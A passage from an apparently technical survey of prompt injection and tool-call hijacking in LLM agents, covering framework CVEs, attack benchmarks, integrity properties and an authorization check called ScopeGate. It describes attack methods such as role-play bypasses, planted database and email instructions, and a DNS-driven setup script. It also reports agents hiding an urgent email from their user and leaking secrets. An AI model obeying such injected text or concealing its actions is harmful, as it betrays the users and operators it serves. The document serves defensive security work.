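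The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt. One prohibited statements that modify the database. Directly telling the model to ignore this rule failed, but asking it to play a different role worked every time. Another restriction limited the model to returning records that belonged to the logged-in user. The application supplied the user's identity but relied on the model to enforce the restriction, and the model stopped following it when the attacker claimed to be someone else.

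In the two remaining attacks, the hostile text came from the database. Anyone could submit a job description, and the chatbot later read these descriptions while answering other people's questions. One attack planted a description to make the chatbot report no vacancies, which worked in every run with the SQL chain and in 60% of runs with the SQL agent. The other attack exploited the agent's ability to run several queries. In every run, it got the agent to read and change records while serving an innocent user.

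Pedro and colleagues reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, whose code for turning questions into queries was very similar. They tried seven models in total and succeeded with every one that could write well-formed queries. A hired team of testers also found vulnerabilities in all five real applications it examined. An automated detection tool found 48% of the attacks the testers had found, so a clean result from it would be weak evidence that an application was safe.

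Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, are less helpful here because the model writes the whole query instead of filling in values in a developer's template. The query has to be restricted in some other way. Pedro and colleagues developed four defences as extensions to LangChain and found them mostly effective, with room for improvement. According to Liu, Deng and colleagues, earlier proposals included tighter database permissions and query rewriting, in which ordinary code adds a condition to whatever the model wrote, for example that every row must belong to the logged-in user.

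### How many flaws need the model?

Some flaws in AI software don't depend on the model's output. For example, a malicious model file can run code when a program loads it, without the model generating any text. Ma and colleagues separated these flaws from those that do depend on output. They took 230 open-source AI components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people to report vulnerabilities, and collected 2,888 reported flaws in them from three public databases. Five security researchers labelled each flaw independently and discussed their disagreements.

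Only 41 of the 2,888, or about 1.4%, required a language model's action as part of the attack.

| Where the model's output led | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Execution of generated code or expressions | 20 |
| Execution of generated database queries | 7 |
| Choice of a tool, or of its arguments, for a privileged action | 7 |
| Unsafe display of model output | 4 |
| Parsing or dispatch of model output | 3 |

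Of these flaws, 51.2% were rated critical. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for how much higher this is than the share among other flaws, so that comparison is less certain than the 51.2% figure.

The table is a good guide to which flaws people report but not to how agents come to harm, because public databases record faults that a maintainer can fix with a new version. Mellafe Zuvic claimed no CVE for the missing argument check in LangChain and LlamaIndex because he considered it a design choice. If an agent with that design sent money to a thief, the incident might never appear in such a count, while each use of `eval` on model output probably would.

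### A hotel search in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft published an account of two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. The researchers demonstrated the first, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels.

The agent had one tool, `search_hotels`, with a city as its argument. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the tool with "Paris". The tool first discarded hotels in other cities, then ranked the rest by how closely they matched the request. It discarded them by writing a small piece of Python and evaluating it. In simplified form:

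```python
new_filter = "lambda x: x.city == '" + city + "'"
keep = eval(new_filter)
```

The first line inserts the model's argument into program text, and the second turns that text into a working function. An argument with the right punctuation could close the quotation marks around the city name early and add code after them. That code would then run on the machine hosting the agent, with the agent process's permissions.

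The developers had foreseen this and written a validator. It accepted only expressions of the expected general form, checked them against a list of dangerous names, and removed Python's built-in functions from the environment where they ran. Microsoft's researchers still found an expression that passed every check and started a program on the host. A list of forbidden names has to cover every route to a dangerous operation, and Python has many. Microsoft calls such lists "inherently fragile" in languages as flexible as Python.

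The attack worked only if the attacker could influence what the agent read and the agent used the Search Plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. The flaw affected only Python versions of Semantic Kernel before 1.39.4.

Version 1.39.4 reverses the logic of the main check, which now permits only a short list of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. It also permits only approved function calls, and the expression can refer by name only to the record being examined. A list of forbidden attributes remains as an extra layer. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), advises users to upgrade or, if they can't, to avoid the in-memory store in production.

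The hotel search itself didn't need evaluation at all. Comparing each hotel's city with the argument takes one line of ordinary code, in which the argument never becomes part of the program:

```python
keep = lambda x: x.city == city
```

The framework has to support more complicated filters than this one, which may be why its developers chose a general mechanism. But that mechanism passed even a simple value like a city name through an interpreter that could run almost any code.

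Upgrading also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises operators to check the period when the vulnerable version was running for signs of an attack on the host, such as an agent process that started a command line. Microsoft sells software that does this kind of monitoring, but the advice is sensible because a successful attack would have given the intruder access to every password and key the agent could reach.

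### A file helper the model was never meant to have

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a sandbox that worked as intended. Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` runs the model's Python code in Azure Container Apps, in an isolated session with its own file system. Code in the session can't access the machine the agent runs on. This seems a good design for an application that has to run code written by a model.

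Files still have to move in and out of the session, so the plugin includes helper functions that run on the agent's side. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, one of these helpers, `DownloadFileAsync`, had been labeled `[KernelFunction]`, which tells the framework to offer the function to the model as a tool. Microsoft says the label was added by accident.

The model could therefore choose `localFilePath`, the argument that determines where the downloaded file goes on the host, and no code checked the path. An injected instruction could have the agent create a harmful script inside the sandbox, where it could do little damage. A second instruction could then have the agent download the script into a folder whose contents Windows runs when a user signs in. Neither step broke the sandbox's isolation, because the transfer function was meant to copy files from the sandbox to the host.

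A related flaw let an injected instruction copy files in the other direction, from the host into the sandbox. The upload helper in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any host path, including the path to a private key.

Agents that used a .NET version older than 1.71.0 were vulnerable to the file-writing flaw. To fix it, the developers removed the label, so the model could no longer call the function. Programmers can still call it from their own code, so the developers also added a check that works out the path's true destination and compares it with a list of permitted folders. They gave uploads similar protections, which Microsoft describes as opt-in, meaning developers have to turn them on.

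The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) lists this flaw as path traversal, a failure to keep a path inside a permitted folder. That describes the missing check but omits the label that put the path under the model's control. An unchecked path is much less dangerous when only the developer's code can set it. An automated search for unchecked paths might therefore rank the function as a minor concern, unless it also examined which functions the framework offers to the model.

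Microsoft concludes that "any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." Many developers already treat web form input this way. The rule also covers arguments a model chooses for an honest user, because the model may have read malicious content while working on the request.

### Parsers that evaluated the call

In both Semantic Kernel flaws, the dangerous step happened inside a tool, after the framework had parsed the call and found the function. Two other flaws were in the parser, so the attacker's code could run before any tool did.

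vLLM is widely used software for running models on a server. Models write tool calls in different formats, so it includes a parser for each. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming, has to convert each argument from text to its proper type, for example the characters "42" to a number. When it didn't recognise the type, it passed the argument to `eval`.

CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw* (2025), a copy of the vLLM project's advisory, lists three conditions for the flaw, CVE-2025-9141. The operator had to enable tool calling and select the `qwen3_coder` parser, and the argument's type had to be missing or unrecognized. An incomplete tool declaration could therefore meet the last condition. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), the flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.10.0 until it was fixed in 0.10.1.1. GitLab classifies it as deserialization of untrusted data, because the parser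 was rebuilding a value from text.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* scores the flaw at 8.8 out of 10 and explains that it isn't critical because an attacker needs a valid login. That requirement is an obstacle to a stranger who contacts the server directly, but it may be a weaker one when an agent uses the server, because the agent's requests already carry a valid login. If the agent reads a hostile web page, the page's author might reach the parser through the agent.

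Xinference, another program for serving models, had much the same flaw, which was recorded on 21 August 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) reproduces the record, which GitHub assigned, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) links it to the GitHub advisory GHSA-x2rj-828p-hx9m. Xinference's parser for Llama 3 passed the model's tool-call output to `eval`. The sender of a request could reach this code by including a list of tools, and could then run commands on the server by using the prompt to influence the model's output.

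The record gives this flaw the maximum score of 10 because an attacker needs no login. *CVE-2026-61539* (Hatagale, 2026) adds that Xinference does not require one by default. The record describes the flaw in "2.5.0 and earlier" but marks every version before 2.7.0 as affected, so 2.7.0 is the safe minimum. OpenCVE's copy of the record listed no known exploitation in late August 2026.

These parser flaws bypass controls that would work elsewhere. Capability gating, which limits the tools an agent may call, and per-call authorization both take effect too late, because the attacker's code runs during parsing. The code also runs on the server that hosts the model, which may be separate from the machine that runs the agent and may serve many other users. An operator who had restricted the agent could still lose control of that server.

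### Repairs at the sink

The parser flaws are the simplest to repair, since the parser only has to stop evaluating the text as code. A tool call's arguments are numbers, strings, lists and similar values, which a JSON parser can read without executing anything. Hatagale reports that Xinference's patch replaced `eval` with this kind of restricted parsing. If the model writes a command where a value should be, the parser either rejects it or returns it as an ordinary string.

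When the developer knows the structure of a database query and needs only a value from the model, a parameterised query keeps the value separate from the structure. When the model has to write an expression, the developer can allow only a small set of syntax, as Semantic Kernel now does. A function that the model doesn't need should not be among its tools. If the application is meant to run arbitrary code, isolation is the main protection, and the developer has to check every function that crosses the sandbox boundary as carefully as the sandbox.

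Where a repair is made matters as much as what type it is. Ma and colleagues compared two repairs for CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in LlamaIndex. The model could write a query that made the SQLite database attach a new file, which let an attacker create files on the machine. An AI coding agent tried to fix this by searching the query for dangerous keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that used a word such as "attach" as a column name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that approves or denies each operation just before the database performs it, so they could forbid attaching files without blocking queries that read such columns.

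The second comparison concerned ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat application that displayed HTML from the model without removing scripts. The coding agent cleaned the text at one point in the program, but some messages bypassed that point and reached the user's browser unchanged. The developers cleaned the text at the final display step, which every message had to pass through.

These cases come from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues asked five AI repair systems, each with four models, to fix the 41 flaws and 75 other AI software flaws that didn't involve a model's output. A repair counted only if it blocked every version of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. To keep the tests consistent, the researchers replayed fixed hostile outputs instead of calling a live model.

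On average, the systems repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved model output, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for other flaws. None of the 20 combinations repaired more than two of the seven query flaws or more than two of the seven tool-action flaws. Code-execution flaws were easier to repair. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of 20, perhaps because a call to `eval` is easy to find and the surrounding code usually shows what value the developer wanted.

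The difference in difficulty is less firmly established than the failures themselves. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.578 times those for the other flaws (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.957). The ratio rose to 0.776 when the researchers adjusted for all their other factors together, but they don't report an interval for that figure. Depending on the system, 27% to 44% of failed repairs left the software working but still open to some version of the attack. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke something legitimate.

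### What remains after the repair

A good repair at the sink ensures that a value is treated as data, not as code. In the earlier notation, the structure of $T(v)$ no longer depends on $v$. But the repair does not ensure that $v$ is the value the user wanted, which depends on the set $A$ of authorised calls.

Repairing the seven tool-action flaws in Ma and colleagues' collection can be difficult because a developer has to block unsafe actions while preserving useful automation, and the same tool may perform both. A syntax filter can't distinguish a harmful call from a useful one when they have the same structure.

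David C of the NCSC notes that prompt injection first came to attention as a form of command execution. Fixing the code that runs model output addresses that part of the problem, but not the model's failure to separate instructions from data.

Suppose the merchant's developer has applied all of these repairs. The parser evaluates nothing, the payout tool uses a parameterised query, and the model can call only the functions the agent needs. The model then writes a call to `update_payout_account` with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The parser reads the account number as plain text, the tool inserts it safely into the query, and the database changes one row, as the developer designed it to.

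## When a valid tool call serves the attacker

No fix at the sink stops the call with `acct_ATTACKER_999`, because the call is well formed and the tool works as designed. In this second form of instruction hijack, the attacker chooses which tool to call, what values to pass, and the order of the steps, all of which the agent normally chooses for its user.

### Tool, argument and order

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to delete the internal comments from a draft contract and then send it to a client. The job takes two tool calls, `remove_comments` and `send_email`. The assistant first reads the client's latest message to find the address, and the client has hidden an instruction in that message.

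The instruction might make the assistant call a different tool. If the assistant calls `forward_thread`, which the employee never asked for, the client receives the company's private discussion of the deal.

It might change an argument instead. The assistant calls `send_email` as requested, but attaches the company's cost calculations along with the contract.

Or it might change only the order of the calls. The assistant sends the contract before deleting the comments, so the client can read them. The employee wanted both calls and every argument is correct, so the log would look wrong only to someone who noticed which call came first.

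A check would need different information in each case. If the assistant never has to forward whole threads, the operator can remove that tool. Catching the extra attachment requires a rule about which files may leave the company. To catch the early email, the software would need a record of whether the comments were still in the file when the assistant called `send_email`. An ordinary dispatcher handles each call as it arrives and keeps no such record.

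Wrong values may be the easiest of these for an attacker to get. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that were producing industrial documents, such as customs classifications and quality-control reports. Attacks that falsified a value succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while attacks that broke the document's format succeeded in 61% to 71%. No tool acted on the outputs in these trials. The results are still discouraging for anyone relying on schema checks, because the attacks that such checks could catch succeeded less often.

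### Four integrity properties

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler to explain what it would mean for the agent to have done what the user wanted. A correct compiler preserves a program's meaning while translating it into machine operations. An agent translates a request in ordinary language into tool calls and then into operations on a computer, so they argue that it should likewise preserve the user's intent. They define four properties and call the combination intent-to-execution integrity.

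| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | An authenticated user's instruction caused every action. The user may delegate authority to outside content, such as a recipe to follow. | A user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent obeys a line in it that says to forward all files. |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data reaches only the destinations that its source permits. | A bug report to a colleague includes passwords from a configuration file. |
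| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant text in the material doesn't change the agent's decision. | A paper praises itself, and a reviewing agent gives it a higher score. |
| Tool Integrity | Each component does only what it declares. | An add-on for generating images also sends the user's login key to a stranger. |

Judgment Integrity has a formal definition. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the material the agent has to read, and $J(q, d)$ the decision it reaches. Let $\delta$ be added text that wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. Then the agent should satisfy

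$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $\oplus$ means applying the addition to the material. A shopping agent fails this test if a planted review leads it to buy a worse product. The user did ask for a purchase, and the review needn't contain any instruction, so an inspection for hidden commands would find nothing. The purchase is still an instruction hijack if the review's author wanted it.

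The definition is easier to use in an experiment than in a running agent. A researcher who writes the test material knows the correct answer and can see whether the added text changed the agent's answer. A framework has no correct answer to check against, because finding the best product is the task the user gave the agent. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this property is harder to formalise than the others and that existing defences do little to enforce it.

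Data Flow Integrity explains how tool calls that each fit the user's request can together leak data. In the bug report example, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent reads `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys, which is a reasonable step in debugging. It then emails the teammate, as the user asked. But an injected line in a log file has led the agent to include the contents of `.env` in the report, so the teammate receives the passwords.

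Call the file read $c_1$ and the email $c_2$. If the operator draws up the set $A$ of authorised calls by looking at tools, file names and recipients, then

$$c_1 \in A \quad \text{and} \quad c_2 \in A,$$

but the sequence $(c_1, c_2)$ still carries a secret to someone who shouldn't have it. Searching the email for things that look like passwords would catch only some leaks. To catch the rest, the software would have to know that part of the message came from `.env`.

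Data can also leak from one session to another. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up one user's private budget, saves it in memory, and later includes it in a reply to a different user.

They argue that the four properties are sufficient because an agent is always doing one of three things: reasoning, constructing an action, or executing it. The properties rule out every way each of these can go wrong. This seems mostly right, though it is less clear that the properties cover the order of steps. The employee did ask for the contract to go to the client, so sending it too early violates Instruction Integrity only if the property covers when an action happens as well as whether it does. Their list of causes is also incomplete, since it covers untrusted data and tools but not an API router that rewrites the model's reply or a backdoor in the model's weights. An action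 caused by either would still violate Instruction Integrity as they define it.

None of the 11 defence systems they reviewed satisfied all four properties.

### Cases without a flaw in the framework

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) demonstrates an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copies a public project and asks the agent to get it running. The agent installs the required packages and tries the program, which stops with an error message that the project needs initialising and a command for doing so. The agent runs the command, as a human developer probably would.

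That command starts a setup script. The script looks up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and runs whatever the record contains. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker a remote session on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The terminal displayed two lines, the second a message that the environment was ready.

The final command was never in the project's files, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could find it there. The attacker could also change it at any time by editing the DNS record. The setup script contains a sink, but that script is part of the attacker's project. Claude Code ran a documented command that fitted the user's request.

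It is hard to say which check would have blocked the tool call, because the user had asked the agent to set up the project and had arguably delegated authority to the project's instructions. The failure fits Tool Integrity better, because the setup script did something undeclared. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. They work for 0DIN, which sells AI security services, and they describe one demonstration without a success rate, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

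GMO Flatt Security examined a similar risk in automated jobs on GitHub. One configuration runs Claude Code to look for duplicates among a project's issues, which are reports and requests from its users. Unless the developer supplies a different token, the agent has the default permissions of Anthropic's GitHub app, which GMO Flatt Security calls powerful. An outsider could therefore write an issue containing an injection to try to make the agent use those permissions. Finding duplicates probably requires far fewer permissions than the app has by default.

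A case from July 2026 looks similar but has a simpler cause. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser. The extension waits for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. Anthropic can fix this by checking that clicks are genuine, whereas the setup-script attack has no comparable coding error to fix.

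### Tools that also return the right answer

Attackers have also published harmful tools that do their advertised job. Qu and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, which placed hundreds of malicious add-ons in a public collection for the agent OpenClaw. Many posed as programs for trading or for managing cryptocurrency wallets. In another incident, someone copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and published a version that also loaded software that steals information.

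Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, based an experiment on the Privacy Filter incident. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document, and offered three similar tools for each. All three returned the same correct output, but one, the counterfeit, also did something the task forbade, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. The agents could inspect the code before running it.

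Agents ran the counterfeit tool in 27 of 60 trials when it was first in the list, and in none when it was second or third. In a repeat of the experiment, an agent ran it once when it was second. These are completed executions, which the researchers recorded in an isolated test environment. An attacker who can get a tool to the top of a search result may therefore not need to plant an instruction.

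Comparing the tools before choosing one eliminated the failures when the harmful code was in the main file. It reduced them from 15.7% to 4.2% across a set of tests that also included more deeply hidden code. But an agent doesn't always have several tools to compare. Seven models that never ran the counterfeit when they had alternatives ran it in 55 of 175 tests when it was the only tool available.

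### How often models make these calls

Published success rates for attacks on agents differ partly because researchers count different things. Some count an attack as successful if the model writes the harmful call, while others require the action to finish. Even completed actions are usually simulated in tests, with a fake bank or mailbox.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an early example of the second method. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, to test agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models of its time. It counted a hijack only when the agent completed the attacker's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for this model,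 and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had held back for testing.

The model is old, so neither figure describes current agents. The difference between them is more useful, because it shows that a developer who had run only the standard attacks on the same model would have greatly underestimated its weakness.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a public competition to collect varied attacks for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

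In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant complies, calling `mark_as_read`, an ordinary tool for an email assistant. Nothing in the summary suggests to the user that a message is missing.

Most successes in the competition required both a harmful action and a final answer that concealed it. For 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the model's tool calls or computer actions matched the attacker's target. The tools and websites were simulated, so the success rates are closer to a measure of attempted harm than of real losses. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for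 single-turn attacks, although more skilled attackers could still achieve higher rates.

The sweep of 27 models by Mellafe Zuvic found much higher rates. An attempted unauthorised call counted as a success, and the test environment prevented any real data from leaving. The mean success rate was 0.603 for 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models, about a threefold difference. Rates varied widely among the flagship models, from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to some high outliers.

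His attacks present the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. In separate tests, he compared this wording with a cruder demand for the same action. The attack's success rate rose from 2.7% with the cruder demand to 45.9% on Mistral Large, and from zero to 57.1% on Gemma 3 12B, but fell from 24% to 4% on Latam-GPT in Spanish. The comparison used one author's scenarios, one way of delivering the injection, and a single conversation turn. For the 27-model sweep, he gives no confidence intervals for the difference between the two groups. He also sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which ones companies use in their agents. The result is a good reason to test a cheap model before giving it a payment tool, but 0.603 shouldn't be read as the failure rate of cheap agents in general.

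Large developers have recently reported far lower attack success rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 96.23% figure matches the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic explains that these rates describe successful attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a deployed product. They measure how often the model followed injected instructions, but not what a particular framework would have done next.

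The test may also be biased because the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to both train and test its models. Astra may resist GPT-Red better than it would resist an attacker that uses different methods.

Outside tests of Anthropic's models show a smaller but substantial improvement. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 tries was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Both results measure attack success in a test environment, not losses to users.

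Zero is an impressive result, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If they were a random, independent sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Even that bound may not hold for real attacks, because attackers don't choose situations at random.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking developers, because the developers have published different amounts of data. VentureBeat's comparison of what they had published by spring 2026 found that Anthropic reported injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, while OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of task. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

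### Three factors

The overall risk depends on what happens before and after the model writes a call:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{hijacked output} \mid \text{exposure}) \times P(\text{execution} \mid \text{hijacked output}).$$

Exposure means the attacker's influence reaches the agent during a task, whether through a hidden instruction, a backdoor trigger or a malicious router. The second factor is the chance that exposure leads to output that expresses the attacker's intent, and the third is the chance that this output takes effect. The equation assumes that hijacked output never occurs without exposure and that every executed hijack does harm.

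With invented numbers, suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, 1% of them expose it to an attack, and 2% of those exposures produce a hijacked call. That makes

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

hijacked calls a month. If the framework runs both, there are two harmful actions. If it has a check that stops nine out of ten such calls, the expected number falls to 0.2, or about one every five months. A model that was ten times as resistant would have the same effect.

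The framework sets the last factor. In Mellafe Zuvic's LangChain test, this factor was 1 for the payout call under default dispatch and 0 with the added check, although the model's output was the same. The framework determines whether a call reaches an external service and whether a person sees it first, though the service might still refuse the call and the person might decline to approve it.

Most of the results above measure only the second factor. In AgentDojo, the simulated tools run the model's calls, so an operator can learn little about their own framework even from a completed action. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is running a public competition against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in real use. Such tests could measure the second and third factors together.

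However, a single average for the last factor can mislead. A list of approved accounts might stop every fraudulent payout but have no effect on the bug report that contains passwords, so an attacker who learned about the list would try the bug report instead.

### Repeated exposure

A low rate for a single attack can become a high one over many attacks. If each has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

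$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attack succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of $n = 100$ attacks succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This assumes that $p$ stays the same and that the attacks are independent, so one attack's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success.

Real tests can check that assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 tries. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. CAISI repeated each of five hijacking tasks 25 times.

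| Test | One try | Number of tries | Observed success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

The success rate always rises with more tries, but by less than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 2% chance of a hijack per attack and the other half have none. The average is 1%, as in the first calculation. After 100 attacks on each task, the vulnerable half will have failed with a probability of about 87% and the other half won't have failed at all, for an average of 43% instead of 63%. More generally, when the rates $p_i$ differ between $k$ scenarios with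 average $\bar{p}$,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^n.$$

The formula is therefore a poor forecast for one fixed set of test scenarios. For a deployed agent, it could instead underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise $p$, and an agent with many users keeps encountering new situations, some of which may be easy to exploit.

### Will better models remove the problem?

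The evidence for this view is stronger than it was a year or two ago. In OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold reduction. If attacks are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds drops from 98% to 19%. Anthropic also reports that the largest agentic-safety gains in Opus 5 were in resistance to prompt injection. If the trend continues, hijacks that begin with planted text could become rare enough to tolerate in many low-stakes agents.

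A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant, though. In the competition, capability and resistance were only weakly correlated, and the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also very capable. OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to adversarial training, in which a model practises against an automated attacker. An operator who upgrades to a more capable model should check whether its developer has done similar work.

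A model's resistance to attack also depends on how it is used. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface. A company that relied on the coding result could underestimate the risk of letting the model operate its accounting software.

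Attackers can use better models too. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's environment, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for defence, but the result shows that tests with human attackers can miss many successful attacks.

Many operators also choose cheaper models for high-volume work, and the low-cost group did much worse in the 27-model sweep. The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's browser tests, which used an attacker that adapted its methods, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Against Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, they succeeded 13.8% of the time without safeguards and 1.9% with Anthropic's improved safeguards.

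OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even a complete solution would not stop a router that changes a clean reply or a counterfeit tool that returns the right answer, because neither attack depends on the model obeying planted text.

Better models reduce the second of the three factors. That may be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to send, but it is a much weaker assurance for an agent that makes payments. At Astra's measured rate, and again assuming independence, 1,000 attacks would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one hijacked call. If the framework runs every well-formed call it receives, a single hijacked call is enough to redirect a merchant's earnings.

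## Authorizing each action before it runs

A framework can treat even a well-formed tool call as a proposal from the model, which separate deterministic code then accepts or refuses. Jin and colleagues built their runtime, Agentao, around this separation, with the host application authorising what the model proposes, but they claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

### Complete mediation

This design follows complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when the usual concern was many people sharing one computer. Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. A framework doesn't meet this requirement if it decides at start-up which tools an agent may use and then runs every call to them without checking again.

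Saltzer and Schroeder added that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This is hard in agent frameworks because a tool call includes no record of what led to it. Checking the values in the call partly avoids the problem, since a framework can check whether an account number is on the merchant's list without knowing where the number came from.

They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that if an operator forgets to permit something, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until an intruder exploits it.

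### ScopeGate's decision procedure

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to fill the gap his audit found, puts both principles into one short function. In simplified form:

```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.tools.get(call.name)
        if rule is None:
            return deny("scope")
        for key, allowed in rule.allowed_args.items():
            if call.args[key] not in allowed:
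                return deny("authz")
        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return deny("money")
        if (rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_idempotency
                and not context.idempotency_key):
            return deny("idempotency")
        return allow("matched")
    except Exception:
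        return deny("error")
```

The function receives the proposed call, some trusted facts about the session, and the operator's policy. It first looks for the tool's name in the policy, whereas the dispatcher's lookup only checks that the tool exists. If someone adds a tool to the agent without writing a rule for it, ScopeGate refuses every call to that tool.

ScopeGate next checks the argument values. For each argument that the operator has restricted, the policy holds a set of permitted values, and ScopeGate denies the call if a value is outside the set. `update_payout_account` has a rule, but the set for `account` contains only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate denies the payout call to `acct_ATTACKER_999` and marks the denial `authz`.

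A call with the merchant's own account would continue to the next check. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's ceiling. This check would apply to a refund but not to the payout tool, which has no amount.

The last test is for an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore repeated copies of a request, so that an agent stuck in a loop doesn't issue the same refund twenty times. For tools that need a key, ScopeGate requires one from the trusted session data, not from the model. It checks only that the key is present, so the payment service still has to use it to discard duplicates.

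A call runs if it passes every stage and is denied otherwise. A call that makes the function crash is also denied, because the final lines turn every error into a denial.

The default denial covers tools but not arguments. As the procedure stands, it examines only the arguments for which the operator has written a set. An operator who wrote a rule for the payout tool and forgot to restrict `account` would get no protection from it. The money ceiling also applies to one call at a time, so it doesn't limit the total of many permitted refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on combined effects as one of the two main gaps that remain in agent authorization. (The other is enforcement while the agent runs.)

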